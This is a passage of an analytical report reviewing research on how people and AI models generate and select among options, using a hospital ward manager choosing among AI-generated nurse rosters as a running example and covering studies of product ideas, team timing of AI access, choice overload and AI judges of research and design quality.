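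*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models a market in which checking work costs more than the expected gain. Evaluators stop checking, and buyers then pay the same for work that took years of learning as for work that cost almost nothing to generate. Skilled producers leave, the average quality of the pool falls, and the cycle continues. The paper describes a possible mechanism rather than an observed market, and the mechanism applies only if buyers can't find another sign of quality, such as reputation.

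*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats human capacity to verify as the scarce input once execution is abundant, and warns that deploying unverified systems can become privately rational. In the ward example, the manager spends her own afternoon reading rosters, while most of the benefit goes to the nurses. If she weighs only her own share of the benefit, she will stop reading sooner than is best for the ward as a whole. Making her answerable for the roster is one way to correct this.

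Reading may get easier too. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) examines what follows if some bounded kinds of evaluation become easy enough to grow along with production. If the effort of a look fell from 0.05σ to 0.005σ with no loss of accuracy, the threshold would rise to about 2.19σ and the number of looks to about seventy. The effort has already fallen for counting nights, but not for deciding whether equal nights justify a nurse's lost evenings. A quick score for that question might have a very low ρ.

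### Putting real numbers in

Nobody seems to have measured σ for hospital rosters, but there are figures for product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from a 2021 product-design course with 200 from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The task was to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for under $50. For half of the AI ideas, the researchers gave the model only the task, and for the other half they also showed it six well-rated student ideas. About twenty college-age Americans then said how likely they would be to buy each product.

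Average purchase intent was 40.4 per cent for the students' ideas, 46.4 per cent for GPT-4's when it was given only the task, and 49.3 per cent when it was also given the examples. Students produced only five of the forty best ideas. Having an AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style did not significantly change their ratings, so better writing alone doesn't explain GPT-4's higher scores.

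The spread of quality was about the same in every pool, although the abstract of *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023), the working paper that preceded the study, had reported a higher variance for AI ideas. Girotra, Meincke and colleagues had expected the model's inconsistency to be an advantage, because when only the best idea counts, a wider spread means a better best idea. The 2026 paper instead describes the advantage as closer to a general upward shift in quality.

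A shift in the average is enough to explain most of the result. This report roughly estimates σ at ten percentage points, using variances from the published breakdown of the ratings, which are rounded to a single digit. GPT-4's lead is then 0.6σ to 0.9σ. With the noise in the ratings included, the bell curve predicts that about thirty of the top forty ideas would be GPT-4's, compared with the actual thirty-five.

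By the same figures, one person rating all the ideas predicts what the market as a whole would buy with an accuracy of about 0.35. The true accuracy may be lower, because ratings of the students' ideas before and after the AI rewrite correlated at only 0.53, less than expected from this calculation. Some of the inaccuracy also reflects differences in taste rather than error. A student who never wears high heels isn't mistaken in refusing to buy a convertible pair, even though she isn't typical of the market. Girotra and colleagues cite earlier work in which no single person, expert or novice, was particularly good at estimating an idea's value, but the average estimate from about fifteen people in the target market was reliable.

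So suppose a company can afford a hundred ratings.

| How it spends them | Accuracy | Expected gain in purchase intent |
|---|---|---|
| One person rates 100 ideas | 0.35 | 9 points |
| Ten people rate the same 10 ideas | 0.77 | 12 points |

The second plan does better even though it leaves ninety free ideas unused. But cheap generation pushes people towards the first plan. Girotra and colleagues estimated that one person with GPT-4 could produce 800 ideas an hour at about $0.63 each, compared with $25 for an idea from a person working alone. Reading one hour's output at twenty seconds an idea would take that person nearly four and a half hours.

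The AI ideas were also more alike. The average cosine similarity between ideas, which is 1 when the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction, was 0.41 and 0.43 in the two GPT-4 pools and 0.22 among the students' ideas. Using these numbers as r in √(1−r) would be a mistake, because they measure closeness of topic, whereas r is about quality. Two ideas can both be for desk organisers even if one is good and the other useless. Since GPT-4's ideas varied in quality about as much as the students' did, their similarity doesn't seem to have reduced the gain from selecting within a pool. But it can leave whole areas unexplored, including some that might contain a better idea.

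Several later models did better on this measure, though Terwiesch and colleagues tested none released after February 2025, and one of the later models kept proposing desk organisers. Ideas pooled from four companies' models were statistically indistinguishable in diversity from the students' ideas. Giving the model a random persona, such as a nursing student on night shifts, came close. Telling it to make its ideas bolder backfired, as many of the ideas converged on added scents. Asking for one idea in each of many fresh sessions produced the most repetitive pool. A manager who reruns the same request twenty times may therefore get less variety than one who asks for twenty different rosters at once, although this would need to be checked for rosters.

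Terwiesch and colleagues suggest generating ideas at scale and then selecting among them. They leave selection to future research, and concede that a great idea has no value if the company develops a mediocre one instead.

### Judgement as knowing what outcomes are worth

A manager who scores rosters needs to know what makes one better than another. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, point out that economic models usually assume the decision-maker already has this knowledge. They separate prediction, which is estimating the current or future state of the world, from judgement, which they define as the effort of working out what each action would be worth in each state. A bank that suspects a card payment needs a prediction of how likely fraud is. It also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with letting a thief through,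 which a fraud detector can't determine.

Their model has a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out better or worse. In an example with invented numbers, the ward manager can reuse last month's roster, which is worth 6 whatever happens, or try a new one, which is worth either 10 or 0. The new roster's value may depend on whether the month is quiet or busy, which are equally likely. For each kind of month, the manager thinks there is an even chance that the new roster would be worth 10.

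| What she has | What she does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Keeps the old roster | 6 |
| A perfect forecast of the month | Keeps the old roster | 6 |
| Judgement of the new roster in both kinds of month | Posts it only if it works in both | 7 |
| Both | Posts it if it works in the month that is coming | 8 |

The forecast that the month will be busy doesn't help her if she doesn't know whether the new roster suits a busy month.

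The table treats judgement as instant, but in the model it takes time and delays the decision. A forecast therefore also saves her from working out how the roster would do in a month that isn't coming. As long as judgement is fairly hard, better prediction makes judgement more valuable. If judgement is so quick that she would have thought through both kinds of month anyway, the two become substitutes, and improving one reduces the benefit of improving the other.

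Agrawal and colleagues assume in this theory that only humans can judge. They reasoned that an AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to work out what people value. People sometimes rely on that assumption when they cite the theory as a reason to expect human judgement to keep its value as AI improves. But the theory only shows what judgement is worth to whoever has it, and can't establish that a language model lacks it. A language model trained on thousands of complaints about rosters might estimate quite well what a lost evening means to a nurse.

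Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), is less definite about this kind of judgement, which a tool may or may not complement depending on its type. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such tools always complement "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that a process is worth starting or improving. On the ward, a manager with this ability might realise that the monthly roster could be a yearly one.

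The 2019 model also assumes that judging a case delays and improves that decision but provides no experience for the next, a simplification the economists relax elsewhere. The selection formula leaves out learning too, since ρ stays fixed however many rosters the manager reads. If reading twelve rosters a month for a year raised her accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6, the practice would help her more than any number of extra options she could realistically read, and an equal drop from relying on the program would do as much harm. The formula also doesn't address whether she should see the options before or after thinking about the problem herself. Settling that requires an experiment comparing early and late access.

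### When there is no single scale

Every calculation so far needs a single number for quality. The manager could average how well a roster suits each of the thirty nurses, but the average can be high even if two of them work nearly all the nights. A penalty for uneven nights would help, but setting its size takes judgement in the economists' sense, and she can't work out the optimal number of looks until she has set it.

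If two rosters are on a par, there is no correct penalty, and σ and ρ have no definite values either. Wang's method of trying several sets of weights would still discard roster A, but it would keep both A+ and B. If neither of those is better than the other, an evaluator can't be more or less accurate about which is better.

Chang's theory raises a further difficulty for the economists' definition. If committing to an option creates reasons, then the manager has no complete set of payoffs to discover before she commits, even with more thinking time or another thousand rosters.

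## Experiments on people selecting AI outputs

One experiment has directly compared early with late access, though with product ideas instead of rosters. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three students forty minutes to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Teams spent fifteen minutes collecting ideas, fifteen selecting and developing the best ones, and ten checking the result. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules that set when its members could use the language model DeepSeek V3.2. Only the member who asked a question could see the answer.

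Four raters, two from industry and two doctoral researchers, scored every proposal without knowing the team's schedule. Originality counted for 70 per cent of the score, and usefulness and detail for the rest. In the table, "screen" refers to when teams stopped collecting ideas and began selecting.

| When the team had the model | Ideas at the screen | Proposals submitted | Submitted text from before the screen | Creativity score |
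|---|---|---|---|---|
| While collecting | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% | 4.88 |
| While collecting, with a warning against relying on it | 13.6 | 2.2 | 51% | 4.71 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% | 4.87 |
| While selecting | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% | 4.52 |
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% | 4.39 |

Participants with early access to the model scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than those with late access, although both groups had it for fifteen minutes and asked it a similar number of questions. Participants with late access did not clearly do better than those with no model.

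Teams with early access reached the screening stage with five times as many ideas as teams without AI, and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access arrived with about four ideas and then mostly abandoned them. Although told to select ideas, they used 29 per cent of their requests to ask for new ones, compared with 11 per cent in the same stage for teams that had the model throughout. The late-access teams submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI.

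The experiment was preregistered, and all four raters scored early access above late access. But the raters often disagreed about individual proposals, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.06 to 0.65 points. The gap is statistically significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers had planned (p = 0.048), but not under two stricter ones. Someone should repeat the study before organisations change how they work because of it.

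The two groups differed in the model's instructions as well as in timing. During the collecting stage, the model was told to supply as many ideas as possible, and during selection it was told to refine and evaluate. Huang and colleagues reply that a team opening an assistant late would normally set it up for selection work. That is reasonable, but a late assistant told to brainstorm might have done better or worse.

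The study also doesn't settle whether the manager should think about the roster herself before she sees any options. Teams with early access had the model from the first minute, and the number of their own ideas in their notes fell from 3.9 to 1.3. Huang and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment by Qin and colleagues (2025), in which writers converged on a model's suggestions if they consulted it before coming up with their own ideas, but not if they consulted it afterwards. Together, the two studies suggest that the manager should write down her priorities, then ask for rosters, and then start discarding, although nobody has tested that order on rosters.

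### How a late idea gets in without a contest

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a model of a team that is short of time. An idea that arrives before the screen has to compete with the others for a place. A late idea arrives already written out, when the team has started developing its proposals. Comparing it with those proposals would take time the team could spend improving them, and that time becomes more valuable as it runs out. The teams also knew that the number of proposals would count a little towards their score. It therefore makes sense to keep the late idea without examining it.

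In a numerical example from the paper, comparing one new idea takes a tenth of the selection stage. With half the stage left, the comparison is worth 0.044 rating points and the lost development is worth 0.042, so the team makes the comparison. With 40 per cent left, the comparison is worth 0.042 and the lost development 0.048, so the team keeps the idea without examining it.

The model also splits the advantage of early access into parts. Suppose a team has n ideas of its own, the AI can supply a more, and the team keeps the k best. M(n) is the expected average quality of those k when the team selects them from n ideas, μ is the average quality of all ideas, and r is the number of late ideas that the team keeps unexamined. The advantage of early over late access is then

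[M(n + a) − M(n)] + [r/(k + r)]·[M(n) − μ] + D.

M(n + a) − M(n) is the benefit of selecting from a larger pool. The term containing r measures how much unexamined ideas lower the average. D accounts for development, since each proposal gets less attention when more of them share the same fifteen minutes.

The data fit the larger-pool explanation better than the explanation that unexamined ideas do harm. Late access to AI didn't lower scores compared with no AI. If unexamined ideas had done much damage, scores should have been lower, unless the model's help with development made up for it.

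The researchers split the model's answers into separate ideas and traced each one through the logs. Among teams with late access, 9.6 per cent of these ideas reached the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9 per cent among teams with early access. Part of the difference arises because late requests were more often for finished text. Adjusting for the type of request reduces the estimated difference from 5.1 percentage points to 3.3.

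Even if the team never discussed a piece of text, the member who asked for it may have compared it carefully with the other proposals. Teams that had the model throughout submitted even more undiscussed text from the selection stage, 11.3 per cent, yet scored as well as teams with early access. So skipping the discussion can't by itself explain the lower scores.

The pool explanation also has a weakness. Huang and colleagues calculate that selecting from twenty ideas instead of four should add about 0.46 points, close to the 0.49-point difference between early access and no AI. The calculation assumes that teams can identify their best ideas, but in the experiment, proposals that predated the screen scored no higher than later ones, which suggests that teams screened their ideas poorly. Early access also improved detail more than originality, so some of its benefit may have come from having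 ideas in writing sooner and having more time to work on them.

The comparison also depends on how many proposals an organisation wants. The main score averages everything a team submitted, so a weak third proposal lowers it. When only each team's best proposal counts, teams with late access to AI scored 0.43 points higher than teams without AI and 0.22 points lower than teams with early access, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055). The manager posts one roster, so the comparison of best proposals fits her case better, provided she can tell which proposal is best.

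### Eight posters in a grid

Image generators often show several results side by side, and the layout could influence which one people choose. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sixteen grids of eight posters and asked which poster in each grid they liked most. The researchers arranged the posters for each of eight themes on a scale from very plain (−3) to very busy (+3). Each theme had two grids, one covering the whole scale and one staying near the middle.

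People selected a central poster in 56 per cent of the varied grids and 34 per cent of the uniform ones. Random selection would have given 25 per cent. Chen and Jiao conclude that variety makes people more likely to select a central poster, so a tool that generates more diverse designs may not lead people to select more diverse ones.

Despite the paper's title, the posters didn't come from an AI system. Chen and Jiao constructed the sets by hand because image models vary too unpredictably for a controlled test. That makes the experiment less realistic, but the way they counted central posters is a bigger problem. These are the positions in each type of grid:

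- **Varied:** −3, −2, −1, 0, 0′, +1, +2, +3
- **Uniform:** −1, −1, 0, 0, 0′, 0, +1, +1

Comparing 56 per cent for the varied grids with 34 per cent for the uniform grids doesn't show that variety draws people to the middle, because the varied grid has two posters at the centre and the uniform grid has four. The paper says that it counted two in each, which gives its figure of 25 per cent for random selection. If people selected the four central posters in the uniform grids equally often, 34 per cent for the two counted posters means 68 per cent for all four, which is more than 56 per cent and would reverse the result. If the analysis did count all four, random selection would give 50 per cent, and 34 per cent would mean that people avoided the centre of the uniform grids.

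The same problem affects a second task, in which people chose the poster that best represented each set. In 66 per cent of varied grids and 38 per cent of uniform ones, they chose a poster that was counted as central.

The 56 per cent in varied grids is still well above chance, and the counting problem doesn't affect it. But people may just like moderately busy posters, whatever other posters are in the grid. To find out, researchers could put the same poster in the middle of one grid and at the edge of another.

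There is some evidence that people favour the familiar when choosing AI images. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, analysed 130,882 chains of remixes on Artbreeder, a website where users make new images by remixing existing ones. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, although more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The researchers caution that the image generator also made some images easier to reach than others, so users' preferences don't fully explain the pattern.

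### Can there be too many?

In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the study that made "choice overload" famous. They set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either six or twenty-four jams. According to the magazine strategy+business, 30 per cent of the people who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the large one.

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder (2010), in *Can there ever be too many options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Results varied a lot between studies, and the researchers couldn't identify any condition that reliably produced overload. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman published a critical comment in the same journal issue, and Scheibehenne's team responded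 in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman*.

In *Choice overload: A conceptual review and meta-analysis* (2015), Chernev and his colleagues examined when overload occurs, rather than whether it exists on average. They found it more likely when options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or people are trying to save effort. This is compatible with an average effect near zero, because studies in which large selections helped would cancel out studies in which they hurt.

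The manager's twelve rosters seem likely to cause choice overload. They are hard to compare, and she isn't sure how much an evening off is worth. None is obviously the best, which OpenJDM's *Option Paralysis* describes as necessary for overload. But unlike a shopper who can leave without buying jam, she has to post a roster by Friday. If the number of rosters overwhelms her, she will probably take the first tolerable one or use a crude rule, such as picking the one with the fewest refused requests.

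The teams that Huang and colleagues studied showed no sign of overload. Teams with about twenty ideas narrowed them down and got the highest scores. However, three people can compare twenty short product ideas fairly quickly, whereas a four-week roster for thirty nurses takes much longer to read.

### Choosing the best idea, or the best-written one

People are often poor judges of their own ideas. In *Productivity is not enough* (2006), Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe compared people who brainstormed together with people who brainstormed alone and then pooled their ideas. Those who worked alone produced more ideas, and more original ones, but the ideas selected were no better. In both conditions, people chose about as well as they would have at random. Their accuracy in the selection model was therefore close to zero, so having more ideas to choose from did not improve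 the selection.

One likely reason is that people distrust novelty. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people who say they want creative ideas still associate novelty with impracticality. Evaluators are also less likely to favour highly novel ideas when they have many to assess, which is a concern when a model can supply hundreds.

The order of the questions also affects which ideas people select. De Freitas and colleagues cite Grumbach and colleagues (2026), who found that evaluators who judged feasibility before novelty selected ideas that were better on average but varied less. Judging novelty first had the opposite effect. A company that needs one exceptional product might accept several failures, so it could reasonably judge novelty first. A ward needs every roster to work, so the manager should check feasibility first.

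Judging a model's ideas well may not improve people's own work. In a study that Youngblood and colleagues describe, students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Expertise and creative ability predicted how good the revisions were, but accuracy in judging the model's proposals didn't. Accurate judgement matters much more for a manager who has to post one of twelve finished rosters than for students revising their own designs.

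Fluent wording could also mislead people. De Freitas and colleagues warn that evaluators may favour AI ideas because they are easier to read, and recommend putting every idea into a common format and hiding whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Two of the studies with measurements give less cause for alarm. When Terwiesch's team had an AI rewrite students' product ideas, the ratings hardly changed. In Huang and colleagues' study of teams, submissions with more AI text scored neither higher nor lower than others on the same schedule. Polish may matter more when readers can't judge the content for themselves, as when a letter cites a regulation that may not exist, than when they are deciding whether they would buy a desk organiser.

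### Taking the machine's advice

The manager could shorten her reading by asking the model which of the twelve rosters is best. People have sometimes followed such advice too readily and sometimes ignored good advice. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

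De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment, published in 2026, in which Lane and colleagues gave people screening early-stage innovations an AI recommendation to pass or reject each one, sometimes with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, especially rejections, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Evaluators who received rationales also engaged less with the submissions themselves, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases, where a second opinion is most useful. Recommendations without a rationale improved decisions compared with people working alone.

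The nurses still need reasons for their roster, but the manager is supposed to check the model's work, and a persuasive explanation gives her an excuse to stop checking. A useful test would be for a hospital to have her record her own ranking before it shows her the model's explanation.

Bad advice can also keep influencing people after it stops. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased classifier went on to repeat its mistakes without it. In another experiment, researchers trained a network on human judgements that leaned one way 53 per cent of the time. The network's judgements leaned that way 65 per cent of the time, and new participants who worked with it moved from 50 to 61 per cent. A similar chain of people only didn't amplify the bias. A manager who followed a model's rankings for a year might pick up its biases in the same way,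 including any tendency to assign night shifts to new nurses.

Telling people to be careful has had mixed results. In the product-design experiment, every answer shown to one group was followed by a warning that the model's output might be inaccurate or incomplete. The share of submitted text that closely matched the model's output fell from 65 to 47 per cent. The teams' scores didn't change measurably, perhaps because the teams were already screening the model's ideas along with their own.

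### Replacing the human selector

If people select so unreliably, a machine might do the job just as well. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, through 20 experiments with 737 people. In vibe coding, a person describes what they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. The goal in these experiments was to produce code that drew a picture matching a reference image of an animal.

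In each of fifteen rounds, an instructor looked at the reference image and the best picture so far, and wrote an instruction for improving the picture. GPT-5 turned the instruction into code for a new picture. A selector then compared the new picture with the previous one and passed whichever was closer to the reference on to the next round. The instructor and the selector could each be a person or GPT-5. Other people later rated how closely the pictures resembled the reference images, and the table gives average ratings for the last three rounds.

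| Who gives instructions | Who selects | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | AI | 2.88 |
| Person | Nobody | 2.26 |
| AI | Person | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | about 1.7 |
| AI | Nobody | about 1.7 |

When a person wrote the instructions, replacing the human selector with an AI did not lower the pictures' ratings. They were slightly higher, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.081). Without any selection, the rating for pictures made from human instructions fell to 2.26.

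Youngblood and colleagues take the result to suggest that people contribute much more by generating than by evaluating. But when an AI wrote the instructions, a human selector raised the rating from about 1.7 to 2.27. A human selector seems to add more when there are more mistakes to reject. People's instructions usually improved the picture, so a selector had few mistakes to reject. The AI's instructions often made it worse, and human selectors showed little deference to the AI, keeping the new version only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when people did both jobs.

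Human instructors may also have compensated for the AI's poor selections. If GPT-5 kept the worse of two tigers, the next instructor could see what was wrong with it and ask for a change.

Dividing the work by role produced higher ratings than simply involving more people. When the researchers randomly gave people three-quarters of the turns and the AI the rest, the rating was 2.23, compared with 2.88 for human instructors with an AI selector. The figures for AI instructors may soon be out of date, because using Claude Opus 4.5 for both roles raised the all-AI rating to 2.25, and stronger models have appeared since.

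The selector's task was also much easier than the manager's. It compared two pictures with a reference image, so one was usually closer to what everybody wanted. The manager has twelve rosters and no ideal roster to compare them with. If she asks the model to reduce weekend shifts for nurses with young children, it can probably check whether the new version does so. The experiment gives her much less reason to let the model choose between rosters A and B, which meet different needs about equally well.

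### From students to head nurses

The students in the product-design experiment earned 45 yuan, about six dollars, and members of the ten best teams could earn up to 50 more. None of them had to use the products, such as a refrigerator that doubled as a calendar. A head nurse choosing a roster works with the people whose weekends it affects, and she knows they will ask her about it. This might make her read more carefully than the students did, or make her choose the roster that is easiest to defend. We can't tell which from the experiments, because nobody asked the participants to justify their selections to anyone affected by them.

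Expertise could also change the results. Huang and colleagues cite a study of design work by Hou and colleagues (2025) in which AI assistance during implementation helped novices but slowed experts. A head nurse who has built rosters for ten years may need far fewer than twenty options to find a good one. But she may reject an unusual roster that would have worked because it doesn't look like the ones she makes. The students who combined shoes with a map had no comparable experience to help or mislead them.

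Forty minutes is also too short for people to find out whether they selected well. The manager learns in the third week that a roster leaves people exhausted, and she can look for the same pattern next month. A hospital group could study this by randomly assigning wards to see the model's rosters either before or after the head nurse sets her priorities. It could then count shift swaps, sick days and medication errors over six months.

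## Can experts and models tell the better option?

A head nurse who has built rosters for ten years should judge the twelve better than a student would, but that depends on what she learned in those years. Two accounts of good judgement, written about 250 years apart, help predict whether she will.

In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", David Hume observes that almost everyone thinks some critics are better than others, even though tastes differ and nobody can prove a preference wrong. He says a good critic has sound sense and delicate perception, has practised judging and comparing many works of the same kind, and is free from prejudice, including any friendship or quarrel with the author. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics.

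Anyone could claim to have delicate perception, and Hume answers this problem with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both find it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein the skill of fire commanders, but in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The field has to be regular, so that the same signs usually come before the same results, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can sense that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. Stock pickers don't have such reliable signs to learn from. Kahneman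 and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Together, the two accounts suggest how far to trust people with different kinds of choice.

| What the person judges | Do the same signs lead to the same result? | When does the person learn the result? | How far to trust them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a run of nights will exhaust a nurse | Fairly often | Within weeks | Quite far, after some years |
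| Whether a letter will calm an angry patient | Sometimes | Within days, if the patient replies | Somewhat |
| Whether a research idea will prove important | Weakly | Years later, if at all | Not far |
| Whether a poster is original | There is no result to observe | Only through other people's opinions | As far as good critics agree |

The first row may be too generous, because the manager finds out how the roster she posted worked but never how the other eleven would have worked. If she always rejects rosters with split weekends, she won't discover that her nurses would have liked them.

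### Editors and 120 research pitches

Research ideas are hard for people to judge. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced each of 120 recent articles from 19 management journals to a pitch that gave only its question and theoretical framing. People then sorted the pitches into four tiers of quality. An answer counted as right if it matched the tier of the journal that published the article. Each tier had thirty pitches, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

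The 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2 per cent of the time on average, and the 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers 31.7 per cent. Majority voting raised the editors' accuracy to 41.6 per cent, on the 89 pitches where one tier won the vote, and the junior researchers' to 40.8 per cent. When Gong and colleagues compared panels of equal size, the editors had no advantage. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would be right, much as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

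The editors didn't reach Hume's joint verdict either. Their agreement on tiers was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A measure that accounts for the order of the tiers gave 0.307. The editors shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

Gong and colleagues also trained language models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers. The best of these models reached 59.2 per cent. Eleven leading general-purpose models, which were given written criteria but not this training, averaged 31.1 per cent, and six of them never put a pitch in the lowest tier. In the other seven social sciences, the best of the trained models scored from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

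The comparison somewhat favoured the models, because they had been trained on thousands of answers in the test's own format and the editors had seen none. Editors also normally have a paper's methods and results when they judge it. It would be worth retesting the editors after showing them a few hundred labelled pitches.

It is also unclear whether the models learned to judge quality. Training may have taught them superficial cues, for example that pitches about family firms tend to come from third-tier journals. Gong and colleagues argue against this because the same models scored near chance before training, but that doesn't rule out cues learned during training. When the researchers shortened the pitches, a large trained model's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, but a small one's fell from 57.5 to 33.3, so the small model had probably relied heavily on wording. Testing the models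 on journals absent from their training would help to show whether they learned to judge quality or only what each journal tends to publish.

Like the editors, general-purpose models seem to be better at comparing pitches than at sorting them into tiers. When asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a trained model and 50 per cent for guessing. The manager only has to compare rosters, so these results are more relevant to her than the sorting results.

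### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They cite Hume's joint verdict of critics as a precedent and treat the whole research community as the critics.

The researchers assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had received far more citations than the other. They trained a model to reason about the two titles and abstracts, rewarding it when it named the more cited paper. They tested it on 1,000 further pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and counted an answer as right only if the model chose correctly both times. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and a model that always named the first paper would score zero.

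The best trained judge scored 82.7 per cent, up from 69.7 before training. GPT-5.4, which had no special training, scored 81.6 per cent and beat the trained judge in computer science. On papers published in 2025, after the period the training data covered, the trained judge scored 83.1 per cent. It also scored 88.5 per cent at predicting which of two conference submissions got better reviews, and 86.3 per cent at predicting which of two papers attracted more attention online. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned something general about scientific value. It may equally have learned what makes a paper popular, since online attention is a measure of popularity.

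Such scores depend on how much the two options in each pair differ in quality. In the bell-curve model of selection, the evaluator with an accuracy of 0.6 picks the better option in about 70 per cent of random pairs. That rises to about 86 per cent when the options are two standard deviations apart in quality, and falls to about 60 per cent when they are half a standard deviation apart. Tong and colleagues chose pairs with a clear winner, while the manager's twelve rosters have all passed the same requirements and may be close in quality. A judge that scores above 80 per cent on clear cases could therefore be of little use to her.

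### Recognising a good idea and proposing one

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers gave six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level in matching the literature those papers cited, and 18 per cent in matching the papers' ideas.

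Researchers working in the same area mostly pursue different ideas, so the human level is itself low, with the 2026 papers matching one another on only 11 to 14 per cent of the idea measure. The models' proposals matched researchers' ideas far more often on which problem to study than on how to study it. Using up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

A proposal could be good even if nobody published it in 2026, so eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without being told which was which. They rated the papers 49.5 out of 100 overall and the proposals 38.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success, and proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on expected success. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weak directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

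However, the paper's own figures give a reason to doubt the matching score. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but got the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, and scored above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Even among these six, the model whose ideas most resembled what the community did next did not have the best ideas, as reviewers rated them. Several of the six are small or fast versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

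*IdeaTaste* tests what models propose, while Tong's and Gong's teams tested whether models could tell which finished work had done well. A person can reliably pick the better of two novels without being able to write either. The manager needs a model to judge rosters, so one that writes poor rosters might still help her rank good ones.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) falls between these tasks. Trehan and Chopra took 19 recent machine-learning papers and made 80 pairs, each matching a next step that a paper's authors recommended with a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models saw each pair in both orders, and they chose the authors' step both times for between 45.0 and 67.5 per cent of pairs. In a small pilot, ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose it 61.1 per cent of the time. A rule that picks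 the option whose wording is closer to the project description would match the authors' choice on 80 per cent of pairs, more than any of the models. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as the correct one, and it would be odd to credit the wording rule with research taste because it scores highest.

Model judges have other weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues cite work in which model judges were worse than experts at comparing research proposals and rated unsound ideas as sound. In the product-design experiment, model judges did not detect the disadvantage of late access that the human raters found.

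### Posters, book covers and prizes

In visual design, no experiment can settle which of two posters is better, so researchers have to use expert judgment or prizes as the standard.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, had three experts choose the better item in 250 pairs of visual designs, brand identities, book materials and technical designs. They then looked for ways to score well without judging the items. Always answering "A" would have scored 95.6 per cent, because the better item came first in that share of the pairs. A rule based on clues in the filenames scored 91.2 per cent.

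After Wu and colleagues shuffled the positions of the options, all five models they tested scored 100 per cent on brands, books and technical designs, and about 84 to 91 per cent on visual designs. The experts had also agreed on every pair in the first three areas. Wu and colleagues admit that those pairs were too easy to show who has taste. To guard against doubtful pairs, they required at least 60 per cent of the experts to agree, but this rule does little because when three people choose between two items, at least two always agree, which is enough to pass.

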